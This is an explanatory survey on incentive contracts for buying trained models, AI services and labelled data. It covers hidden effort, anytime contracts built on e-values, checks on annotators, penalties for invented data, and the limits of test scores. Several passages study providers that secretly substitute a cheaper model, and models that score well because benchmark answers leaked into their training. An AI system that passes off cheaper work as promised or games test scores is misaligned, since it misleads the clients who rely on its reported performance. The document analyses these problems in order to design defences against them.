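The first condition makes the provider's promise credible even though the client can't watch the work. It also sets a minimum price for each level of effort, equal to the expected payment under the min-pay contract. In the ten-item example, a provider that promises an accuracy of 0.9 has to charge at least 1.44 on average, although the work costs only 1. If it charged less, it would earn more by delivering the free model. It can then add whatever fixed fee the client will accept.

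Who writes the contract can therefore affect how much work gets done. When the hospital writes it, the hospital settles for the free model if the improvement is worth only 1.2, as in the earlier example. Suppose that the free model is worth 5 to the hospital and the better one 6.2. A provider who knows these values can charge a fixed fee of about 4.76 plus 4.14 for a perfect score, or 6.2 on average. It then does the work for a profit of 5.2, compared with 5 from selling the free model. The two sides together are better off because the work is worth more than it costs, but the provider takes the whole gain because the hospital pays, on average, exactly what the model is worth to it.

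With many kinds of client, finding a menu that guarantees even a fixed fraction of the best profit is NP-hard, but there is an efficient method for menus with a small, fixed number of options. The best menu with k options earns at least k/min(n, ℓ) of the best profit, where n is the number of kinds of client and ℓ is the number of effort levels. With ten kinds of client and five effort levels, two options secure at least 40%. The provider can also offer options in which the amount of work it does is random. The best menu of this kind is easy to compute, and in some cases it earns about n times as much as any ordinary menu.

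The hospital's ignorance of costs still matters because it has to judge whether the provider's promise is credible. An upper limit on the cost difference would again be enough. The hospital can trust the promise if the extra pay for doing the promised work, compared with every cheaper alternative, exceeds that limit.

Iyer, Sun and colleagues (2025) see less need for such incentives in *How to sell a service with uncertain outcomes*, arguing that large cloud platforms with highly regulated parent companies can commit to the work they promise. In their setup, the client pays an upfront price, sees how good the trained model is, and then either pays a further price to use it or rejects it. Letting the client reject the model never lowers the provider's maximum profit, but charging only the upfront price can lower it by a factor of up to 2.9 when there are ten equally common kinds of client.

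A provider's ability to commit in this way matters most when the improvement is worth only slightly more than it costs. Suppose the hospital already owns a model with an accuracy of 0.8 and would pay up to 1.2 for one with 0.9. A provider whose work is hidden can't credibly charge less than 1.44, so the two sides make no deal. A provider that can commit could charge anything between 1 and 1.2, and both sides would gain.

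## What changes when the deal is repeated or can end early?

A hospital that buys a triage model may use it for years and order updates from the same learner. Over repeated orders, the learner can infer the hospital's needs from its payments. But unlike with a single delivery, the hospital may end the deal partway through, and the two sides then have to settle what it owes.

### Payments that tell the learner what to collect

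In the work of Poiani and colleagues, a principal learns about a stream of providers. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reverse the roles, with one learner who returns for T rounds and learns about the principal. The hospital's patients resemble one of k known populations. The learner can buy examples from any of them but does not know which one is right. Each round goes as follows:

1. The hospital announces a rate c.
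2. The learner decides how many examples to collect from each population, which the hospital cannot see.
3. The learner delivers a model.
4. The hospital puts a model into use, either the new one or an earlier one.
5. The hospital pays c times the test accuracy of the model in use.

Whenever the rate is above zero, the hospital has to use the model it has just received. The learner can then divide its payment by the rate to get a noisy estimate of how well that model works on the hospital's patients. A learner that has been buying data from the wrong population will notice that its pay is low.

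Each side's regret is its loss relative to a benchmark. The hospital's benchmark is using the best model of a given class in every round, free of charge. The learner's is delivering whichever model of that class earns it the highest payment in every round, without buying any data. Neither side can match its benchmark, since finding the best model takes data, so the question is how fast each regret grows.

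### Pay for a while, then reuse the models

Suppose the hospital pays at a rate of 1 for the first N rounds, so the learner receives the full value of each model, and suppose the learner's regret over those rounds is of order N^x, with x below 1. The learner loses a point of pay for every point of accuracy a model lacks, so the shortfalls of the N models add up to at most the learner's regret. On average, each model falls short of the best one by at most about N^(x−1).

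The hospital then stops paying and, for the remaining rounds, uses models picked at random from those it already has. Its losses are of order

- N in the paid rounds, because the payments absorb the models' full value
- T · N^(x−1) in the unpaid rounds, because the old models are not quite the best

A longer paid phase raises the first loss and lowers the second. The two losses balance at N = T^(1/(2−x)), and the hospital's regret is then also of order T^(1/(2−x)).

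Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the learner a strategy for which x is 2/3. Over N paid rounds, the learner collects about N^(2/3) examples, each from a randomly chosen population, and trains a separate candidate model for each population. In rounds when it buys data, it delivers a random candidate to see what the hospital pays. In all other rounds, it delivers the candidate that has scored best so far. The data costs about N^(2/3), and the trial deliveries lose at most about as much. With n examples, a model's error exceeds the best possible by about 1/√n. Here that is about N^(−1/3) per round, which also adds up to about N^(2/3) over N rounds.

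With x = 2/3, the hospital pays for T^(3/4) rounds and its regret is of order T^(3/4). No sequence of linear contracts can guarantee a better rate against a learner whose regret is always of order N^(2/3) or less. Such a learner can collect at most about N^(2/3) examples, so on some tasks its models must fall short by N^(−1/3). The hospital then loses T/N^(1/3) in accuracy and about N in payments, and the sum is smallest when N is T^(3/4). Measuring its own accuracy does not help the learner in the worst case, because without enough examples it does not know which models are worth trying. The proof covers only linear contracts, so another kind of payment might do better.

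A hospital that collected the data itself could use the learner's strategy with T in place of N, for a regret of T^(2/3). This is lower than with delegation because the hospital would benefit from each example in all T rounds, while the learner earns from it only in the paid ones. Ignoring constants, over 10,000 rounds the hospital would collect about 460 examples itself. If it delegates, it pays for 1,000 rounds and the learner collects about 100. Halving the average loss per round takes eight times as many rounds without delegation and 16 times as many with it.

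Linear pay still does better in a repeated deal than in a single one, where it guarantees about 63% of first-best utility. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero because the hospital pays for the work once and keeps the models. This doesn't work if the hospital reaches the model through the provider's servers, because it then has nothing to reuse. Old models also get worse if the hospital's patients change over the years.

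### How rational the learner has to be

The result depends on a *rationality assumption* that the learner's regret grows more slowly than the sum of the rates the hospital offers. This assumption is fairly mild for the contract above. Because the hospital fixes the rates in advance, the learner cannot change later terms and gains nothing by holding back a good model. Averaged over the learner's own beliefs about the task, maximizing expected profit does at least as well as following the simple strategy.

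The hospital's side of the assumption is harder to meet, because the hospital needs an upper bound on x to choose N. If x were 0.9 instead of 2/3, the balance over 10,000 rounds would require about 4,300 paid rounds, not 1,000. The theory also describes growth over very many rounds, but a hospital might order a dozen updates. With so few, the learner could profit most by collecting no data.

An agent with low regret can also have poor judgement. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies agents who favour whichever action has earned the most so far, as many standard learning algorithms do. In its example, the agent has three actions, which succeed never, half the time or always and cost the agent 0, 1/6 or 1/2 per round, respectively. Each success is worth 1 to the principal. The best fixed contract earns the principal 1/3 per round, or 400 over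 1,200 rounds.

Now suppose the principal pays slightly more than 2/3 per success for 600 rounds and nothing afterwards. The agent always succeeds in the paid rounds and makes a profit of about 100. When the pay stops, the middle action still has a running total of about 100, and each further round lowers it by only 1/6. The agent therefore keeps choosing the middle action for another 600 rounds without pay, until its profit is gone. The principal ends up with about 500.

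Guruganesh and colleagues prove that some plan of this form is always optimal against such agents when contracts are linear. It doesn't work against more sophisticated learning algorithms. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' rationality assumption also rules it out, because unpaid work on that scale increases the learner's regret without increasing the pay on offer. Their hospital already has the models, so it doesn't need unpaid work.

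The trick also requires the principal to know when the relationship will end. Guruganesh and colleagues show that the trick's advantage over a fixed contract shrinks as the end date becomes less certain.

### When the client can leave at any time

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies contracts with an uncertain end. The provider uses trained models to answer a series of tasks, rather than training new ones, and can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. Either side can usually cancel such services, but in the paper's formal model only the client decides when to stop, using a rule the provider does not know.

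Suppose the better model passes three quarters of its tasks and costs 1 per task, while the cheaper one passes a quarter and costs nothing. For a single task, a payment of 2 per pass is just enough to make the better model worthwhile for the provider. But a client who needs only one success, such as a proof of a particular theorem, will leave after the first pass, so the provider receives 2 whichever model it uses. Getting that pass costs the provider 4/3 on average with the better model and nothing with the cheaper one, so it uses the cheaper one. Paying more per pass doesn't help, because it raises the profit from both models equally. In general, when the client leaves after the first success, pay per success fails whenever the ratio of the models' costs exceeds the ratio of their pass rates.

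The min-pay contract for a fixed number of tasks pays only if every task passes, so it also fails if the client leaves after the first failure. The record then always contains a failure, and the provider is never paid. The provider loses 4 on average with the better model and nothing with the cheaper one.

A limit on the length of the deal does not solve the problem. With at most two tasks, the client has four possible exit rules. The table gives the provider's expected profit with the better model and then with the cheaper one:

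| The client leaves | 2 per pass | All must pass: 2 after one task, 4 after two | 4 if passes at least equal failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one task | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 2.00 / 1.00 |
| After two tasks | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 1.75 / 1.75 |
| After a pass on the first task, otherwise after two | 0.63 / 0.88 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 2.50 / 1.75 |
| After a failure on the first task, otherwise after two | 0.88 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.25 | 1.25 / 1.00 |

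The first two contracts work if the client commits to one or two tasks, but fail if the client leaves after an early pass. The contract in the last column never makes the cheaper model more profitable.

### Paying on a running likelihood ratio

That contract is one case of the general solution. The client keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. After each task, it multiplies the ratio by the probability of the result under the cheaper model and divides by the probability under the better one. In the example, a pass divides the ratio by 3 and a failure multiplies it by 3. When the client leaves, it pays a fixed sum B if the ratio is 1 or less, and nothing otherwise.

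Velasevic and colleagues prove that no contract that works for every allowed exit rule has a smaller maximum payment. The required sum is

B = the largest value, over all exit rules, of (extra expected cost of the better model) / (total variation distance between the two models' records at exit)

For a single exit rule, this is the two-level formula for the min-budget contract. The same pass mark works for every exit rule because, wherever the client stops, a ratio below 1 means the better model was more likely to produce that record. In the example, staying for two tasks is the most expensive case, at 2 divided by 1/2, or 4.

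A deal of up to five pass/fail tasks has 458,329 possible exit rules. Instead of checking each one, the client can work backwards from the last task, asking at each point whether stopping or continuing would tempt the provider more.

The running ratio is an example of an *e-value*, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the provider uses the better model. If so, the ratio after one task is 1/3 with probability 3/4 and 3 with probability 1/4, which averages 1. An e-value is like the return on a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis at fair or worse odds. A return of 20 or more is strong evidence against the hypothesis, because it occurs at most one time in 20 if the hypothesis is true. Statisticians call a running sequence of evidence an *e-process* if its average is at most 1 wherever one stops. A client can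 therefore watch the results arrive and leave at any time without invalidating the test.

### Screening applicants with e-values

E-values were first used in contract theory for a different problem, in which quality is hidden rather than effort. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2022) considers drug companies that already know whether their drugs work and a regulator that doesn't. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and leads to approval of 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million and doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million and applies. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless.

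The remedy is to let each company choose how its permitted profit depends on the trial's results, provided that a useless drug would earn, on average, no more than the trial costs. Dividing the permitted profit by that cost gives an e-value, and every e-value corresponds to an acceptable offer. A company with an effective drug does best by choosing an all-or-nothing test whose false approval rate is the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. This rate is 10% for the $100 million drug and 1% for the $1 billion drug. According to *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026), Tetenov tied the approval threshold to these two amounts in 2016, and Bates and colleagues later added the menu of different rewards.

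Here a large e-value earns the company money, because the hypothesis under test is that the drug is useless. The provider in Velasevic and colleagues' contract instead loses its payment when the e-value is large, because the hypothesis there is that the provider kept its promise.

Bates and colleagues also allow several rounds of testing, up to a number fixed in advance. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, remove that limit. The agent pays once to enter and can leave at any time, and the principal can also announce a stopping rule. When the agent receives a single payment at the end, no stopping rule lets bad applicants profit if and only if the payment divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

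The principal can also pay in instalments that it never takes back. Suppose providers submit finished classifiers to a hospital, and entering the test costs each of them $100. The hospital could pay $160 when the evidence that a classifier meets its standard first reaches 2, another $40 at 4 and another $80 at 8. A classifier below the standard reaches these levels with probability at most 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so its provider can expect at most $80 + $10 + $10 = $100, which only covers the cost of entry. This keeps bad models out, but a provider who could make a good one may still not find the effort worthwhile.

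### What an anytime contract costs

Velasevic and colleagues test their contracts with data from a public leaderboard that scores AI agents on fixing 50 software bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 fixed 61% of them at an average cost of $27.03 per task, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 50% at $8.05 per task. Opus 4.1 costs 3.4 times as much but succeeds only 1.2 times as often, so paying per success fails if the client leaves after the first success.

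Even a client that committed to exactly 25 tasks would need a budget of about $1,130 to make Opus the more profitable choice, and a client free to leave earlier would need at least as much. The client pays this sum all at once, so if it leaves after the first task passes, it owes the whole amount for work that cost the provider about $27. Velasevic and colleagues suggest that discounts and refunds could spread out the payments, but they do not explain how. Longer deals need larger sums, since B must cover at least the extra cost of the longest one.

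An honest provider also risks going unpaid, because the client can leave without paying as soon as the ratio exceeds 1. With these two models, a single failure on the first task raises the ratio above 1, and in a deal without a time limit, such a client would avoid paying at least 78% of the time. The client could offer a more lenient cutoff, but one failure raises the ratio only to 1.28. With any cutoff at or above that level, a client who left after one task would have to pay whatever the result. If the client might leave that early, no payment, however large, would get it the better model. Larger steps, such as a month's tasks at a time, would help because each step would provide more evidence.

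A client who doesn't know the models' pass rates can still keep a similar score by betting a fixed stake on failure in each round, using only the pass rate that the provider promises. For the two Claude models, a stake of 0.46 reproduces the likelihood ratio exactly, and nearby stakes require only a slightly larger budget. However, the client needs both models' pass rates and costs to set the budget.

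The theorem covers only two models, so a third may still be more profitable for the provider. In another test, a contract designed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both in their "High" versions, also deterred the use of every other Claude model on the leaderboard. Such a contract does not always deter other models. Suppose the better model passes 90% of tasks at a cost of 1, the alternative passes 40% at a cost of 0.5, and the deal lasts at most three tasks. The contract that deters this alternative pays about 2.90. If the client leaves after the first failure, the provider loses 0.59 on average with either model, but only 0.57 with a third model that passes 10% of tasks at a cost of 0.52. The third model is worse and more expensive than the alternative, but it makes the client leave sooner, which saves the provider the cost of later tasks. The provider loses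 money even when it honestly uses the better model, because the contract guarantees only that this model is more profitable than the alternative.

### From serving answers to delivering data

Much of this applies to a labelling firm that sends a hospital a batch every week. The hospital can check a few labels from each batch, update the ratio and cancel when it likes. Repeated training also fits the theorem, which allows any kind of score and lets its odds depend on earlier results. The hospital would have to know those odds for each new model, including how they change as the learner's data accumulates. The hospital also has more reason to leave early than a client who buys answers, because it keeps the models and data it has received.

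The assumption that the provider picks one policy for the whole deal is harder to apply here. Under the contract that pays 4 in the two-task example, passing the first task secures the payment, since failing the second only brings the ratio back to 1. If the client stays for both tasks, a provider who starts with the better model and switches to the worse one after passing the first task earns 2.50 on average, compared with 1.75 for staying honest. Similarly, a labelling firm could build up a good record and then put in less effort.

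Pay per success does not have this weakness, because the provider's effort on each task raises its expected pay for that task. If the number of tasks were fixed and the client paid slightly more than 2 per pass, the provider would use the better model every time, but the client would have to give up the right to leave after the first pass.

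## Should a data provider be paid on the accuracy of the trained model?

A hospital with its own engineers may want to buy only the labelled data and train the model itself. It could still base the payment on the model's accuracy. Whether this works depends on how many people supplied the data and whether each label has a right answer.

### One provider, one score

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow for paying a data provider on the trained model's accuracy. In their example, the provider delivers either a dataset or a model trained on it, and the model's accuracy is a natural way to judge both. The contracts for trained models also work for datasets because they don't depend on who runs the training. With a fixed algorithm, 1,000 careful examples give the same odds of each test score whether the hospital or the provider trains the model. The distribution matrix and the provider's costs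 are therefore the same, so the same payments make the same amount of work most profitable for the provider.

A hospital that buys data instead of a finished model also knows which algorithm produced the score and how many examples were used. The number of examples is a poor basis for payment, though, because a provider could fill the order with guessed labels. The provider also has to trust the hospital, which could train the model badly, pay less because of the low score, and then retrain it properly. The two sides can prevent this by specifying the training code in the contract.

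### Twenty labellers, one score

Now suppose that 20 freelance labellers supply 50 examples each. On the hospital's learning curve, n examples give an accuracy of 0.95 − 10/n, so the labellers' 1,000 examples give 0.94. If one labeller delivers nothing usable, accuracy falls only to 0.9395. The hospital would need about 200,000 test cases to bring the score's standard error down to the size of that loss, and it still couldn't tell from the score which labeller had shirked.

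Linear pay doesn't need a precise test, but pooling data from several providers weakens its incentive too. A single provider who receives $50 per percentage point of accuracy collects 500 examples. If the hospital splits the $50 equally among 20 labellers, each pays the full 20 cents for an extra example but receives only a twentieth of the reward, and together they collect about 112 examples. To get 500, the hospital has to offer every labeller the full $50 per point, so it pays a total of $93,000 for data that cost $100 to collect.

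### Paying each worker by the others' data

An early solution leaves the joint score out of the payment. Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2015), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, consider a statistician who wants to estimate an unknown function and asks each worker for its value at one point. More effort makes a worker's answer less noisy, but the statistician sees only the answer. The payment to worker i is

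c_i − d_i · (worker i's answer − prediction from the others' data)²

The prediction comes from fitting the model to everyone else's answers. On average, the squared gap equals the variance of the worker's own answer plus the error of the others' prediction. The worker controls only the variance, so the statistician can set the two constants as follows:

- d_i is 1 divided by the amount by which one more dollar of effort would reduce the worker's variance, measured at the desired effort.
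- c_i is the cost of the desired effort plus the average deduction at that effort.

Suppose that five workers estimate the same quantity, such as the volume of a tumour on a scan, and that e dollars of effort give an estimate with a variance of 100/e. The hospital wants each worker to spend $20, which gives a variance of 5. At that point, another dollar lowers the variance by 0.25, so d is 4. The average of the other four estimates has a variance of 1.25, so the expected deduction is 4 × 6.25, or $25, and c is $45. A worker who spends e dollars then expects a profit of

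40 − 400/e − e

This is zero at $20 and negative at any other amount. A worker who spends either $10 or $40 expects to lose $10.

Cai and colleagues prove that each worker has a single best level of effort, whatever the others do. If four of the five workers spent only $10 each, the fifth would expect to lose $5 but would still do best by spending $20. When everyone makes the desired effort, the payments on average just cover the cost of that effort, so the statistician achieves the first-best outcome.

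This result is much stronger than the 63% guarantee for linear contracts, partly because the workers can owe money. In the example, a worker pays the hospital whenever their estimate is more than 3.35 away from the others' average. If errors follow a normal distribution, a diligent worker would owe money about 18% of the time. Under limited liability, the hospital would have to drop these fines and leave the workers a profit.

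The statistician must also know how effort affects each worker's variance. The errors must be independent and average zero, and there must be enough other workers to make a prediction. If the true value at some test point later becomes known, the statistician can use it in place of another worker's answer. The method covers linear and polynomial regression and some related estimators, whose average error depends on the answers only through their variances. Neural networks generally lack this property. *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings* (2017) extends the payment rule to several buyers who compete for the same sources.

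### When careful annotators disagree

Much of the data for tuning language models comes from people who compare two chatbot answers and choose the better one. Two careful annotators can choose differently, so a label that differs from an expert's isn't necessarily a mistake. Liu and colleagues, who compare bonuses with linear pay for this work, call the tuned model's performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for one annotator's effort. The company tuning the model mixes each annotator's labels with other people's and with AI-generated data, and judges the model on dozens of measures. It still can't ignore careless work, because studies have found noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, and noisy labels make the tuned model worse.

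The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons and count how often the expert's labels match the original labels. Liu and colleagues estimated how well this could work on four public datasets: PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and Skywork. For each comparison, they used ratings or a public preference model to estimate how likely a person would be to prefer each answer. From these estimates, they calculated the lowest error rates that any expert check could achieve.

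On the first three datasets, even an ideal checker who knew these probabilities would need 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator to judge reliably whether the annotator was careful. On Skywork, where one answer is usually clearly better, far fewer were enough. An annotator might label 1,000 comparisons a week, and the company would have to check a few hundred of those. A company that could afford that could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

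Liu and colleagues propose *self-consistency checks* instead. The company shows an annotator some comparisons twice and counts how often the two labels match. The annotator is compared only with their own earlier choices, so differences in taste between people don't matter. In the simulations, this check usually brought the company closer to first-best utility than an expert check did. The advantage was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most comparisons are close. An expert check can be better if the expert and the annotator both have clear preferences and nearly always agree.

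The datasets are real, but the careless annotators are simulated and guess at random. A real annotator could always choose the first answer and be perfectly consistent without reading anything. The company can make this harder by swapping the order of the answers the second time, but an annotator who always chooses the longer answer would still pass.

### Questions with known answers

*Golden questions* are comparisons with known answers that the company mixes in with the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study a bonus for annotators who do well enough on them. Their analysis leads to two criteria for choosing the questions:

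- The answer should be highly certain, so that a wrong choice is strong evidence of carelessness.
- The question should look like the ordinary ones, because an annotator who recognized it could answer it carefully and guess on the rest.

A company needs far fewer checks when the right answers are more certain. Suppose it wants to tell an annotator who is always careful from one who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons, with about a 6% chance of mistaking either one for the other. Four out of five careful people, including experts, prefer the same answer on ordinary comparisons, while 19 out of 20 do on golden questions. A careful annotator who sees the same comparison twice chooses differently 1% of the time.

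| Check | Matches, always careful | Matches, guesses on a fifth | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's label on an ordinary comparison | 68% | 64% | about 1,700 |
| Golden question | 95% | 86% | about 100 |
| Repeated comparison | 99% | 89% | about 40 |

Repeated comparisons need the fewest checks to catch an annotator who always chooses the first answer, but golden questions also work, since that annotator would get about half of them wrong.

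Liu, Cai and colleagues selected golden questions from preference data using a reward model, which predicts how people will rate an answer. They then ran experiments with paid participants recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies. The golden questions revealed the participants' behaviour better than the instructed checks common in surveys, which tell respondents what to answer. Such an instruction is easy to spot, so a careless annotator can follow it without reading the other questions properly.

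### Invented data

Contributors who expect payment for the amount of data may invent some of it, and generative models make this cheap. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, compare each submission with everyone else's. If the data are single numbers, the method works as follows for each contributor:

1. Draw one number at random from the other contributors' data.
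2. Calculate what share of their remaining numbers is no larger than the one drawn.
3. Predict that share from the contributor's own submission.
4. Penalize the contributor by the square of the prediction error.

In the basic version, the organizer uses a prior belief about the possible distributions to make the best prediction that genuine data allow. Altering the data can't improve this prediction on average, so a contributor does best by submitting the data unchanged. More genuine data make the prediction more accurate. If an honest contributor submits n numbers and m of the others' numbers remain for comparison, the contributor's expected penalty is at most (1/n + 1/m)/4. With m at 1,000, raising n from 100 to 400 lowers this limit from 0.00275 to 0.00088.

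For images and text, the method applies the same comparison to several numerical features and averages the penalties. Clinton and colleagues also give a simpler version that needs no prior belief. With this version, honesty is only approximately the best strategy, but the approximation improves as contributors submit more data. In their experiments, contributors who padded their submissions with output from image generators or language models received larger penalties than honest ones.

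The method assumes that all genuine data come from the same distribution. It could therefore penalize a clinic with unusually old patients for providing honest data, even though those data might be just what the hospital needs to train its model.

Honesty is also the best strategy only if the others are honest. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, prove that no useful payment rule can remove this dependence when contributors supply data for estimating the average of a normal distribution. If nobody else collects data, a contributor can invent some for free, and there is nothing to compare it with. In Cai and colleagues' model, each worker has a best level of effort regardless of what the others do, because workers can make their answers noisier but cannot invent them.

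The marketplace that Chen and colleagues design needs only two contributors. The cheapest collects almost all the data, and the second cheapest collects a single point as a check. If a point costs the first contributor 20 cents and the second 50 cents, the total cost is only 30 cents more than if the first collected everything. No other mechanism can earn the contributors a higher total profit. But a single point is a very noisy benchmark, so a risk-averse contributor might refuse the deal.

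A hospital with its own test set doesn't need a second contributor, because its test cases are real and a model trained on invented data will usually score low and earn the provider little. If invented data produced a model that scored well on a large, representative test, the hospital would have little reason to object.

### Paying experts for proof

Some data are never used to train a model, so their provider can't be paid on a trained model's accuracy. For example, OpenAI hired software developers to review tasks for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that measures how well language models write code. *Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) studies how to pay for such work when the buyer can verify the expert's evidence.

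The buyer must decide whether to include a task. The expert has a private initial estimate of the probability that the task is flawed, and reports it to the buyer. She then looks for either proof of a flaw or proof that the task is sound, and chooses how hard to search. She can hide proof but cannot forge it.

For a given reward, the expert would rather look for what she already thinks is true, because she is more likely to find it. The buyer usually gains more from proof of the opposite, because it would change the decision. Zou shows that the buyer can do no better than to pay only for proof, with nothing for the initial estimate or an unsuccessful search. If a wrong decision costs the buyer $1,000 and experts' initial estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the best rewards are:

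| Cost of the most thorough search | Reward for proof of a flaw | Reward for proof of soundness |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $88 | $88 |
| $100 | $284 | $0 |
| $200 | $72 | $0 |

When searching is cheap, equal rewards work well even though experts look for what they expect to find. At a cost of $25, every expert who is at least 57% sure either way searches as thoroughly as possible. A search that thorough always finds the proof if it exists, so if it fails, the buyer can conclude that the opposite is true.

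Once the most thorough search costs more than about $50, the buyer does better by rewarding only one kind of proof. The model is symmetrical, so either kind will do. At that point, the reward rises from $161 to $185, but the chance of paying it falls from 73% to 45%. The buyer makes more mistakes but saves enough on rewards to make up for them. Experts who think the task is sound now have a reason to look for flaws.

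Above about $140, the best reward drops sharply, because experts search less thoroughly and a failed search is weaker evidence that the task is sound. The buyer also pays for some proof that doesn't change its decision. In the last row of the table, an expert who initially thinks a flaw is more than about 53% likely still searches and may earn the reward, but the buyer would reject the task even if she found no flaw.

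### When the model's score is the better measure

Even with a single provider and clear right answers, the hospital can choose between testing the model and checking the labels. Suppose the provider guesses 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, so that about 50 are wrong. If careful labels are always right, a doctor who relabels 100 random examples will find at least one error 99% of the time. The model's score is much less informative. If the guessed labels are worthless, accuracy falls from 0.94 to 0.939, and the hospital would need about 46,000 test cases to bring the standard error down to that difference.

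The score is more useful when every label is correct but the dataset as a whole is poor. If the provider pads the order with near-copies of 100 cases, the doctor will find no errors, but the model will learn little more than it would from those 100 cases, which give an accuracy of about 0.85. A model with that accuracy has a 10% chance of getting at least 90 out of 100 test cases right, compared with 96% for a model trained on 1,000 different cases. The score can also reveal that the provider collected only easy cases, if the test includes hard ones.

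Paying on the model's score is therefore better when one provider supplies most of the data and the main risk is a poor choice of cases. The hospital also needs unseen test cases with agreed answers and must be able to train the model soon after delivery. If many people contribute, careful people disagree about the labels, or training comes much later, paying on checks of the data gives each contributor a stronger incentive.

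A hospital that buys labels from a firm can pay the firm based on the model's score, since the firm is responsible for the whole dataset. The firm knows who labelled each example, so it can pay its workers based on how they do on golden questions and repeated items.

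## What does a test score leave out?

A hospital that pays for a model based on its test score assumes that the test cases resemble its future patients, that the learner has never seen those cases, and that accuracy is all the hospital wants. The contract models in both founding papers of 2023 include these assumptions.

### Test cases from the wrong patients

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues expect the principal to test on historical data or on data it gathers shortly after putting the model into use. Historical data are available immediately, but they describe past patients. Suppose a fifth of next year's patients will come from a new clinic, and a model is right for 70% of those patients and 94% of the rest. It would score 94% on last year's records but be right for only 89% of next year's patients. Testing on last year's records also gives a profit-maximizing learner no reason to label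 cases from the new clinic, because they cost as much to label as any others and don't raise the score.

Researchers have measured such gaps by rebuilding the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that differences between the old and new images explain most of the drop. The models kept their ranking, and accuracy on the new images rose roughly in line with accuracy on the old ones. A steady drop does little harm to the learner's incentive, because more data still means a better model, but it is a serious problem for a hospital that needs a certain level of accuracy. If the drop were ten points, a model that just met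 a pass mark of 0.94 would be right 84% of the time.

Language models lose accuracy after even small changes to a task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares scores on 89 coding tasks before and after minor changes to the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

The software around a model can affect its score more than the task does. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% with the standard setup. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% respectively (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A contract that pays on a score therefore needs to name the test software, which should be the software the hospital will use.

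### Tests the learner has seen

Every score reported on a private test reveals a little about the hidden answers. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) explains that Blum and Hardt proved a developer can use these scores to overfit the test over time without seeing it. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving unfamiliar puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

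The measured effects of reusing a test set are small. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) notes that a 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of overfitting in competitions on the platform Kaggle. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they chose the best of 30 training settings twice, once by the score on a separate validation set and once by the test score itself. Choosing by the test score raised the final score significantly on every benchmark. But on CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same settings nearly half the time. For 20 of 24 pairs of model design and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

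Training on the test items is another matter. When Fregonara and colleagues did so as a check, their models scored between 98.9% and 100%.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looks for the same thing in four public base models, which are language models before any fine-tuning. An item counts as leaked if the model writes out the complete question and its reference answer when neither was in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval and 80% of those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives each model's average over 20 benchmarks, before and after marking every leaked item wrong:

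| Base model | Reported average | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The second column can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some leaked items anyway. ERNIE's score on HumanEval falls from 100 to 3.66, which is very unlikely to be its real ability. The method also misses any leaked item that the model did not recite. Still, a client who paid for the highest average would have bought the model with by far the most leaked answers.

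A leak does not always raise scores this much. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models, one of which was deliberately trained on test items in the last stage of training. The gain was smaller than expected: the model scored about as well as the best comparable models, and well below a perfect score.

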